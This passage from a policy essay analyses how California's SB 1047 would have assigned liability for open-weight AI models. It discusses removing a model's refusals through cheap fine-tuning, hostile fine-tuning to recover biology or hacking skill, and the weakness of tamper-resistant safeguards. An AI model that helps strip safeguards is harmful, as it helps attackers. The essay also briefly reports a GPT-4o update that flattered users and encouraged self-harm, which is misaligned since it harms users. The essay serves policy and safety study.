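Falling computing prices would also have lowered the threshold at which a fine-tuner became responsible for its copy, relative to the original model's training. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, the threshold was 30 percent of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. At $33 million or less, a developer needed at least 3×10^26 operations to reach the $100 million that made a new model covered, and a fine-tuner could become responsible by spending a tenth as much. So for models trained at the going price, the original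 developer would have remained responsible for a smaller relative amount of fine-tuning as computing became cheaper, until the threshold settled at a tenth of the smallest covered model's training cost.

Only spending on computing power counted towards the $10 million threshold. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the bill ignored spending on better training data, which could improve a model considerably without more computation. A company could therefore have spent $50 million on expert-written examples and $5 million on computing power for fine-tuning without becoming a developer under the bill.

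### A gap in the definition of a derivative

The table describes the first and last models only as "not a new covered model" because the enrolled text does not quite support calling them derivatives, although everyone explaining the bill seems to have assumed they were. No commentator appears to have raised this problem in 2024, so the analysis below is based on the statute's wording and does not come from the campaign.

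Section 22602(f) of the enrolled text listed four kinds of derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

The difficulty is the cost condition in the third item. The $20 million fine-tune meets it, but the $5 million one costs too little, and the $8 million one fails both conditions. The $5 million and $8 million fine-tunes are not covered models either, so on a literal reading they fall outside both definitions.

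This would have reversed the bill's purpose. The original developer would have had some responsibility for a specialised derivative that a company spent $20 million making, but not for a copy whose refusals somebody had removed for a few hundred dollars.

The gap would also have grown as computing became cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $33 million, a fine-tune using 3×10^25 operations or fewer could not cost more than $10 million. No copy would then have fit the third item on the list unless the agency raised the limit on operations.

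The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake. Under the committee's June text, a fine-tune that used 3×10^25 operations or more was a covered model, and one that used 3×10^25 or fewer was a derivative. In August, the drafters added the same cost condition to both definitions, so a derivative had to be small and expensive. To remain the opposite of "large and expensive", the derivative definition would have had to cover fine-tunes that were small or cheap.

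The inflation clauses suggest similar haste. The subdivision defining covered models had two dollar figures by then, but its inflation clause still referred to "the dollar amount" in the singular. The subdivision defining derivatives had no inflation clause, so from 2026 its $10 million figure would have gradually diverged from the $10 million figure it was supposed to match.

The sponsors' explanation supports the same reading, since Calvin described the threshold only as relief for the person doing the fine-tuning. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Thezvi, who read the bill line by line, concluded that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million.

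Law firms disagreed about what the clause meant. Pillsbury told its clients that any fine-tuned covered model was a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, reported that a fine-tuned model was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power. That was the bill's test for a new covered model. Its definition of a derivative applied to fine-tuning "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations.

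A court would have had good grounds for counting cheap fine-tunes as derivatives despite the wording. Small fine-tuners did not need the cost condition to protect them, because the definition of "developer" already excluded anyone below the covered-model thresholds. The other three kinds of derivative had no minimum cost, and it would be strange if an untouched copy were a derivative but stopped being one after five dollars' worth of fine-tuning. Many cheap fine-tunes would have fit one of those other kinds anyway, since people who put a model into an application combine it with other software.

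Other parts of the bill also treated small changes to a model as important. The safety protocol's tests had to account for post-training modifications, including fine-tuning of any size. The final sections required courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

A judge could even have reached the sensible result by reading "the cost of which" as describing the limit of 3×10^25 operations, not the fine-tune itself. A derivative would then be any copy fine-tuned with no more than that many operations, whatever the fine-tuning cost. This reading is somewhat forced, because the legislature used the same phrase in the definition of a covered model to mean the cost of the training actually done. It would also have stopped working once 3×10^25 operations cost less than $10 million.

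A developer facing a penalty could still have used the literal reading to argue that the legislature had defined its terms and that a court should not extend them. But winning that argument might not have helped much. If a downloaded model needed only a cheap adjustment before someone could use it to build a weapon, the original had arguably "materially enabled" the harm, whatever the law called the adjusted copy.

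## What did the original developer owe for copies it no longer controlled?

Under the enrolled bill, the original developer kept some but not all of its duties for a copy that someone else had downloaded and changed. The California Legislature limited certain duties to derivatives that the developer controlled and wrote the rest without that limit.

| Duty | Which derivatives | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
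| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controlled | Before training |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those the developer controlled | Before training |
| Put senior staff in charge of employees' and contractors' compliance | Those the developer controlled | Before training |
| Keep filing annual compliance statements | Those the developer controlled | While the model or such a derivative was in use or on offer |
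| Report safety incidents | Those the developer controlled | Within 72 hours of learning of one |
| Test for the risks of post-training modifications | All | Planned before training |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | All | Before training and again before release |
| Take reasonable care that people can trace a model's actions to it | All | Before release |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All | At release |

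The developer had to meet nearly all of its duties for other people's copies before releasing the model. After release, it still had to reevaluate its procedures and safeguards every year. If it later learned of an unreasonable risk, it presumably had to take the file off its website, because the bill banned making a model with such a risk available. It did not have to find existing copies or monitor how people used them.

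In one of the earliest complaints, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected in April that incident reporting was incompatible with open source because a developer would have to monitor every downstream use. The final bill addressed this by requiring reports only for incidents affecting the model itself or derivatives under the developer's control. The 72-hour reporting deadline ran from when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe it had occurred. The legislature also dropped a duty, described by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, for the original developer to place "reasonable requirements" on the developers of derivatives.

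Testing was the most demanding of the developer's duties that extended to copies held by others. The developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modification and addressed the possibility that somebody would use the model to modify other models or create a new one. The protocol also had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Testing a downloadable model with its refusals in place shows little, since users can remove them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, noted that SB 1047 did not explicitly require developers to disclose results both with and without safeguards, although the Board of Frontier Models might have asked for this in its guidance.

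### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until August, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The August amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. This shifted the focus from how confident the developer could be in the result to what it did. A company that can't see what happens to its model after release can much more easily prove that it tested the model properly than vouch for thousands of copies on other people's computers.

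In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm. thezvi agreed that the new standard was more relaxed, but denied that the old one had ever required proof that nothing would go wrong. He was probably right, since the old standard already included the word "reasonable". But opponents had some excuse for reading the duty strictly, because in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written of the original developer "guaranteeing" the safety of fine-tuned copies.

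Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it would reduce. If a $1 million test lowers the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, it prevents $5 million in losses on average, and a developer that skipped it would look careless. Nobody would have had such exact figures for an AI model, so a court would have had to decide, probably after hearing experts disagree, what a sensible developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

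The bill gave the court four things to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer put the protocol into practice;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

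The quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with other developers' plans were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not escape liability merely by following a poor plan to the letter. The comparison was awkward for open-weight models because it considered how powerful models were but not how they were released. An open-weight developer could not rely on monitoring users as a closed company could, and a court could have called its plan inferior for that reason or decided that the fair comparison was with other open releases. Thezvi raised the opposite worry, that a court might accept the industry's normal practice as reasonable even if it was reckless.

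The ban on release applied whenever there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it did not mention care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined such a risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is almost circular, though courts regularly work with such definitions. A developer could therefore do everything a careful company would do and still have to withhold the model if it found that a serious danger remained.

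Read literally, the ban also applied to a developer that tested its model carefully and missed a danger nobody could have detected. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at release, since the surrounding duties all require care. But the bill did not specify this, so thezvi's assurance that a developer could be liable only for failing to take reasonable care slightly overstates the text.

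### What "materially enabled" meant

The June text covered harms that a model "caused or enabled", a broad phrase because almost any useful tool enables almost anything in some small way. In August the legislature changed it to "caused or materially enabled" but did not define "materially". Thezvi took the word to mean that the model must have made a real difference to whether the harm happened.

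The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the attacker would not have managed the same harm without it. Calvin's overview gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The developer could be responsible if its model gave the criminal real help, but not if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

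The three exclusions from critical harm applied this idea to particular situations. One excluded harm from publicly accessible information, so a model that recited instructions from a popular website would not have caused a critical harm, whatever the reader did with them. Before August, this exclusion did not specify who had to be able to find the information, so a developer could have pointed to papers that only a specialist could locate and understand. Calvin wrote that under the amended wording, the bill would cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon. The exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have protected a developer whose model carried out an attack itself.

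Another exclusion covered harm caused by a larger system that included the model, if the model added nothing material to the system's ability to do harm. For example, the bill would not have held the model's developer responsible for harm caused by a hacker's program that used the model only to translate its menus into English.

The last exclusion covered harms that the developer's own acts had not caused or materially enabled. It protected a developer whose model was incidental to an attack, but it gave open-weight developers no general protection because releasing the model counted as one of those acts. Storing the model also counted, so a developer could still be liable if thieves took the parameters from a badly protected server.

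But-for reasoning is difficult when several powerful models are available. Suppose two companies have published equally capable models and an attacker uses one. Its developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used the rival's model, and the rival could have made the same argument if the attacker had used its model instead. The exclusion for public information prevented this argument because it did not count anything other covered models could provide. The exclusion for the developer's own acts contained no such rule. A judge would have had good reason to reject an argument that excused both companies, but the bill did not settle the question.

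### Disclaimers in open licences

Developers of open software usually offer it "as is" and disclaim liability for any damage. Some licences also require users to compensate the developer for claims arising from their use. SB 1047 made both kinds of term void "as a matter of public policy" so far as they would waive a liability under the bill, make it harder to enforce, or shift it to someone else in exchange for access. The rule expressly included contracts of adhesion, which are standard terms, such as those of an open licence, that the other side can only accept or refuse.

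The rule against disclaimers would have affected open-weight developers less than it may sound. The Attorney General and the victims of an attack would not have agreed to the licence, so its disclaimer could not have bound them even without the rule. The rule would have mattered more to a company that downloaded a model and then suffered harm itself, or one that had promised to cover the developer's losses. It did not affect disclaimers of liability that did not arise from a violation of SB 1047, for example if a model wrote faulty code or gave bad advice. A developer could still have forbidden users to build weapons or attack infrastructure, because such a term waives nothing, but the term alone would have been a weak safeguard against someone planning a crime.

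The bill blocked another way around liability by requiring courts to disregard corporate formalities in some cases. If a large company had purposely and unreasonably limited its liability by setting up a subsidiary with few assets to release a risky model, the court could have made both companies pay.

### Penalties, damages and who could sue

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking its safety duties under the bill. The final text capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation, based on average market prices when it was trained. Earlier versions had based the cap on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The penalties applied to violations from 2026.

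Under the enrolled text, any death, injury or property damage was enough for the state to impose a fine, although Thezvi's guide says a fine required a critical harm. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of a catastrophe could have faced a penalty even if the first attack did only $50 million of damage, below the $500 million in the definition of critical harm.

The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. For punitive damages, the bill referred to California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. The April version provided for monetary damages "to persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text did not specify who would receive damages. Penalties would have gone to a state fund for law enforcement.

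Injunctions were the only remedy that could easily come before a disaster. According to Calvin, existing California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would have kept them fairly rare. An injunction against an open-weight model would not have been much use after release. The developer had to publish its redacted protocol early, but it had up to 30 days after first releasing the model to send the Attorney General its statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risks. By then, anyone who wanted the parameters would have had them. A worried employee might have warned the state sooner, and the bill protected employees who did.

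SB 1047 itself gave members of the public no right to sue, but it preserved their rights under other laws. Early versions anticipated lawsuits under those laws by directing the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for cases brought by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capability.

### A $600 million attack

Suppose that in 2027 a developer publishes a model it trained with $150 million of computing power. A stranger downloads it, spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it to stop refusing harmful requests, and has it break into the control systems of a regional power network. The resulting blackout causes $600 million of damage.

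The original developer would first have disputed whether the altered copy was still its responsibility. The stranger who altered it had spent far too little to count as a developer under the bill. The drafting gap over cheap fine-tunes, described in the previous section, would probably not have relieved the original developer of responsibility if its own model had materially enabled the attack.

The attack meets the definition of critical harm because a power network is critical infrastructure, the damage exceeds $500 million, and the model carried out the attack. If the model had only given advice, the Attorney General would have had to prove that its instructions were "precise" or that the blackout was a grave harm of comparable severity. If the damage had been $400 million, the Attorney General would have had to rely on comparable severity alone.

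The exclusion for public information doesn't apply, because the model acted rather than just supplying text. The stranger probably connected the model to hacking tools, but the model made the decisions, so it contributed materially to what those tools did. The developer's best argument would be that the attacker could have done the same by other means. This would be persuasive if freely available programs were just as good at breaking into power networks, but hopeless if no other tool came close.

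A developer would not have violated the bill merely because a stranger's copy of its model caused harm or because it could not shut that copy down. The Attorney General would have had to identify a duty the developer had neglected and, to obtain a penalty, also prove that this violation caused the damage. Much therefore depended on what the developer did before release.

| Before release, the developer | Likely result |
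|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, tested it thoroughly and found no such ability | Probably no violation |
| Tested the model only with its refusals in place | Probably a violation; a penalty if proper tests would have led a careful company to hold the model back |
| Found the ability and published the model anyway | A violation of the release ban, with a penalty and damages, perhaps punitive |
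| Tested carefully and found nothing, but later missed an annual audit | A violation, but no penalty for the blackout, which the missed audit did not cause |

The maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation, equal to 2.5 percent of the $600 million in damage, and $45 million for a later one. Damages were the larger threat, since a court could in principle have ordered the developer to pay for all of the damage. The stranger would also have been liable and faced prosecution, but few people who attack a power network can pay for the consequences.

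### Were developers already liable?

Supporters said very little of this was new. The *Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers "already have liability" under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm. California's Civil Code supports the general claim. As the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, it makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. The California Legislature (2025) listed the same rule as existing law when it considered AB 316, a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had caused harm autonomously.

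Under this rule, the power company in the $600 million case could have sued the developer without SB 1047. It would have had to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. The stranger's role would have made this difficult, because courts hesitate to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime and usually ask how foreseeable the crime was. The developer could have argued that it had trained the model to refuse and that the stranger had deliberately defeated this protection. The power company would have answered that everyone in the industry knew how easily people defeated such protections.

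SB 1047 would have settled much of that argument by requiring developers to take reasonable care over derivatives and defining post-training modification to include the removal of safeguards. A developer could then hardly have claimed that nobody expected safeguards to be removed. Thezvi believed that the duty already covered derivatives and that the bill only made this unambiguous. Courts might have ruled that way, but a company deciding whether to release a model would have noticed the difference between a probable duty and an explicit one.

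He also listed other changes. Courts would have considered the developer's protocol and whether the developer had followed it. Redacted protocols and audit reports would have been public, making it easier for plaintiffs to find out what a company had done and for careful companies to defend themselves. The Attorney General could have sued without waiting for a victim to do so. An order against a dangerous release would have had a firmer legal basis than a general duty of care provides.

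On this basis, thezvi argued that if releasing a model carelessly was already unlawful, the bill could not be a ban on open models, and a company that felt threatened must have been planning to be careless. This is a strong reply to the claim that SB 1047 created an entirely new liability. It is less convincing against a company that expected to be careful but feared a mistaken verdict, because a clearer duty, a public prosecutor and a paper trail make lawsuits more likely, including those the developer ought to win.

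### The case for blaming the user

Opponents thought the person who did the harm should be responsible for it. CalChamber argued in April that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and not default "automatically" to a developer who could not foresee or block every possible misuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a complaint from the trade group Chamber of Progress that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" from third parties as well as from the model itself. In July, Fortune (2024) reported critics' view that regulating models instead of their uses left developers afraid of liability for whatever customers did to the models. A letter to Wiener dated 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, predicted that big companies would share fewer models because the bill would hold the original developer liable for someone else's misuse.

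All four objections came before the legislature adopted "reasonable care" and "materially enabled", which partly addressed them. The April text did not make liability automatic, since it required reasonable safeguards and prohibited release only where an unreasonable risk remained. No version of the bill relieved the user of responsibility, because its duties added to those under other laws. The law often holds two parties responsible for the same loss, such as a burglar and the security firm that left the door open.

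CalChamber's wording also contains a concession, because a developer that could not have foreseen a misuse would have had a good defence under a standard of reasonable care. The harder case is a misuse that the developer can foresee but cannot block once the parameters are public. Opponents thought only the user should be held responsible, because the developer could no longer control the copy. Supporters thought the developer should be held responsible too, because it had control until it chose to publish.

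## Could the developer of a downloadable model have met that duty?

A developer that planned to publish a model's parameters would have had to take nearly all of its reasonable care before release. People can remove a model's ordinary safeguards by fine-tuning it, so showing that the model refused dangerous requests at release would have proved little. The developer would have needed to show that even a modified version lacked the dangerous ability, build in safeguards that survived modification, or withhold the parameters.

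Most of the evidence on whether these methods work appeared after the veto. It is still a fair test of the bill because the penalties would have applied only to violations from 2026 onward. A court hearing the first case could have read the August 2025 experiments and asked why a developer had ignored them.

### Testing the version an attacker would make

In August 2025, OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had recently estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI team considered this method flawed because a determined attacker would modify the model first.

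The team assumed an attacker with expertise in training models, data on the dangerous subject and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch. That assumption suits the bill fairly well, because fine-tuners would have become responsible for the result only if they spent more than $10 million. The original developer therefore had to worry mainly about cheaper modifications, and a seven-figure budget covers most of that range.

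The researchers made one version that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

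Fine-tuning improved the model's biology scores considerably. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. Human experts were better than it at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it matched o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

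The extra training barely improved the models' hacking ability. A small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

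This is the clearest public example of a developer running the kind of test the bill called for, but OpenAI was judging its own product, largely against another of its products. The margin in biology was thin, since OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High only a month earlier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. They didn't fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

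The study also left out some of the harms in the bill, including serious crimes the model might commit while acting with little human oversight. And OpenAI's definition of High in biology concerns help for novices, but a model could also materially enable a weapon by helping experts.

The comparison with other open models would have carried less weight in court than the finding that the model was below High. The bill's exclusion for public information did not count what other covered models could provide, so a developer could have pointed only to ordinary sources or to models too small for the bill to cover. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually make open models dangerous.

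### How common such tests became

While the legislature was debating SB 1047, developers published very little about tests of this kind. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and publicly described the model's weapons tests in one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors. Bowen and colleagues could not tell from that sentence whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. In separate hacking tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", the models still refused some requests. The documentation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, soon after the veto, contained no safety evaluation.

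Reporting had hardly improved a year later. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately modified version before release. The reviewers cautioned that a developer may run tests without mentioning them, but a court could not have given a developer much credit for tests that left no record.

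By October 2026, at least one other developer had published a comparable procedure. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, a Swiss open model, tests each release candidate alongside versions with the refusals removed. The team does this for every kind of malicious use it examines, including weapons. It also gives early access to three outside evaluators: a security company, a defence research centre and a government laboratory that specialises in weapons of mass destruction. A safety lead then recommends for or against release.

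This procedure is more independent than OpenAI's but less demanding in one respect. It removes refusals to reveal what a model already knows, while OpenAI also tried to teach its model more. A developer that only removed refusals could miss an ability that modest specialised training would bring out.

There is still no standard test of whether a model's safeguards withstand modification. Most research on modified models has tried only fine-tuning, although other alterations can also weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues reported that nobody yet knows which attacks a developer must try and which are redundant. Results also vary with the settings of each attack, so a developer can make a model look safe by choosing settings that weaken the attack.

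### Safeguards built into the parameters

If a model does have a dangerous ability, the developer might try to suppress it so thoroughly that nobody could recover it at reasonable cost. In August 2024, the month the legislature passed SB 1047, Tamirisa and colleagues published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which offered a training method for doing this. The co-authors included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill. Supporters of the bill could reasonably have hoped that developers would soon have a technical way to meet the duty.

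Later tests disappointed that hope. Two other research teams found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects, according to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The wider record is similar. Inventors of such defences often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, as Casper and colleagues found. (A step is one round of adjusting the parameters.)

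O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, instead removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They reasoned that knowledge a model had never acquired would be harder to restore than knowledge its developer had suppressed after training.

A simple program searched every document for terms associated with the subject. In one version, the researchers discarded everything it flagged, which was 8 to 9 percent of the documents. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

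They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid the other safeguards, so a user can weaken those without meaning to.

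But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The exclusion for public information would have excused this weakness if the attacker had given the model an easily found web page, but probably not if the model had turned specialist papers into a usable plan.

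Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. It does not reliably stop a model from producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, though neither was the bill's main concern. Hacking is the more serious gap. The knowledge needed to attack a computer system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it, and Casper and colleagues list filtering such subjects as an unsolved problem. A developer might therefore have been able to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of a model without having comparable protection against attacks on power networks.

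OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of the data on a subject achieves little, since a model may still learn the subject from the rest. The company cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, and the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the material on their target subject, even if that meant losing harmless documents.

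Their result would be hard to apply directly to a covered model. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of this size on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3×10^22 operations, and the smallest covered model would have used more than 4,000 times as many. The models were not chatbots, and the researchers measured their knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological threats. Filtering might not work as well in a far larger model that can infer missing facts from what it has read.

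The attack was also small by the bill's standards. It used less than a tenth of 1 percent as many tokens as the original training. The bill could leave the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing power as the smallest covered model. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which a small company could easily afford. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that anyone who could run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands more. They thought good training data would be the real obstacle, since other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the harmless dataset and tests used in the study.

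This evidence supports the Assembly committee's doubt in June 2024 that a developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after such extensive fine-tuning. But the final bill required reasonable care, and filtering looks like a reasonable precaution for biology. If filtering used 0.83 percent of the computing power, as in the experiment, it would cost $830,000 for a $100 million model. A court could well have expected a developer to try it or explain why it had not.

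Some researchers have looked for stronger protection by restricting access to part of the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence in which users can retrain most parameters while the developer protects a small group that matters for safety, for example by encrypting them. The threat model excludes attackers who delete or replace the protected parameters, so the result does not show that the defence would work for a fully open release.

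### Holding the parameters back

A developer can always correct or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

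Staged release is meant to preserve some of that flexibility. The developer first gives access to a small group, watches for unexpected abilities, and publishes the parameters only if it finds nothing alarming. None of the ten developers in the review reported doing this for safety reasons in 2025.

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws. It gave selected security partners access first while it tested and strengthened its controls, and later published the parameters.

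The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking. A delay can still give defenders time to find and repair flaws in important software, but once the parameters are public, everyone has the access the partners had. The benefit would be smaller for a model that helped people make biological weapons, because no software update protects against a new pathogen.

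SB 1047 would have left room for staged release. Its pre-release duties did not apply to evaluation, so outside experts could have tested the model first. But letting partners use the model to protect their own networks would arguably have gone beyond evaluation, in which case the duties would have applied before the partners got access.

The developer could also have kept the parameters private permanently and offered the model as a monitored service. This would have met the concerns about downloaded copies, but outsiders would have lost access to the parameters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of over 45 AI experts and practitioners, argues that openness improves safety because outsiders can examine models and develop their own protections. It compares open models to security tools that both hackers and defenders use,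 which specialists generally believe do more good than harm when published.

A court applying a standard of reasonable care could have counted these lost benefits as part of the burden of withholding a model. They would have mattered most where the danger was modest or defenders could act quickly. The comparison with security tools is much weaker for biological weapons. François and colleagues also acknowledged gaps even in the protections they favoured, including limited defences for AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

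### Which models could have been released?

A developer could probably have released a covered model that turned out to be no more dangerous than gpt-oss-120b. The developer would have needed to attack the model as a well-funded outsider might, include the harms that OpenAI's study left out, and keep records that others could check. The tests had to be as thorough as a careful company could make them, but they did not have to prove that nobody would ever find a dangerous use.

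The release ban would almost certainly have stopped a developer from releasing the weights of a model that could help novices make a known biological weapon once somebody removed its refusals. Bowen and colleagues call open-weight release "clearly unsafe" when a model has dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. The developer could still have offered such a model on its own servers if its monitoring and other protections were good enough.

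A filtered model would have been harder to judge. Its developer might have found no dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning but been unable to rule out that a better-funded attacker would succeed after 100,000. There is no accepted threshold for adequate resistance, and Casper and colleagues doubt whether present methods can meaningfully hinder an attacker. The court would have had to estimate how many people could mount the larger attack and how much the model would then add to what they could already do.

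A model like GLM-5.3 would have posed a different problem, because great skill at finding software flaws does not prove that a model can cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, models were far from carrying out whole attacks alone. By August 2026, however, Axios was reporting that Chinese open-weight models had come close to American ones in hacking ability, so the older results would have offered little reassurance. A two-week delay would have helped a developer's case under SB 1047 only if the developer had used it to test what modified copies could do.

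*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff helped to write, is one of the first detailed attempts at a common practice. It recommends worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before release and sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after malicious modification. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one.

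The zones would have given a court a useful structure but no clear boundaries. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds for open-weight models. They think these thresholds should be lower than those for closed models and should also depend on how well society can withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country with strong controls on synthetic DNA sales but not in a country without them, even though people in both could download it.

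The bill would have compared a developer's precautions with those of other developers. In 2025, that comparison would have favoured a careless company, since nine of the ten developers in the review reported no tests on modified versions. A court could still have found the common practice inadequate, and OpenAI had shown that a developer could do better. But OpenAI had an unusually large budget and its own advanced training software. The bill did not specify how much of that effort a university or a smaller company would have had to match, though the state agency might have clarified this in guidance.

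## Who campaigned against the bill in the name of open source, and how?

The best-known opponents of SB 1047 were investors, startup founders, Meta and a group of prominent AI researchers. Most of them began campaigning only after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. Until then, trade associations had led the opposition. In its April analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the opponents as the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. It counted "a host of tech companies" among the supporters.

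According to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), open-source developers also objected to the bill, at a generative AI symposium in May and at a town hall with Wiener at GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. In June, investors in hundreds of technology companies took up the cause. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that the industry had activated a network of AI companies and produced opposition out of proportion to public opinion. Klein's organization backed the bill, but the two main investor campaigns did work roughly that way.

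### Andreessen Horowitz

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most visible campaign. On 19 June it published an interview from its podcast with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said the bill had blindsided startups and investors. He wanted the law to punish people who misuse models and place no liability on those who build them.

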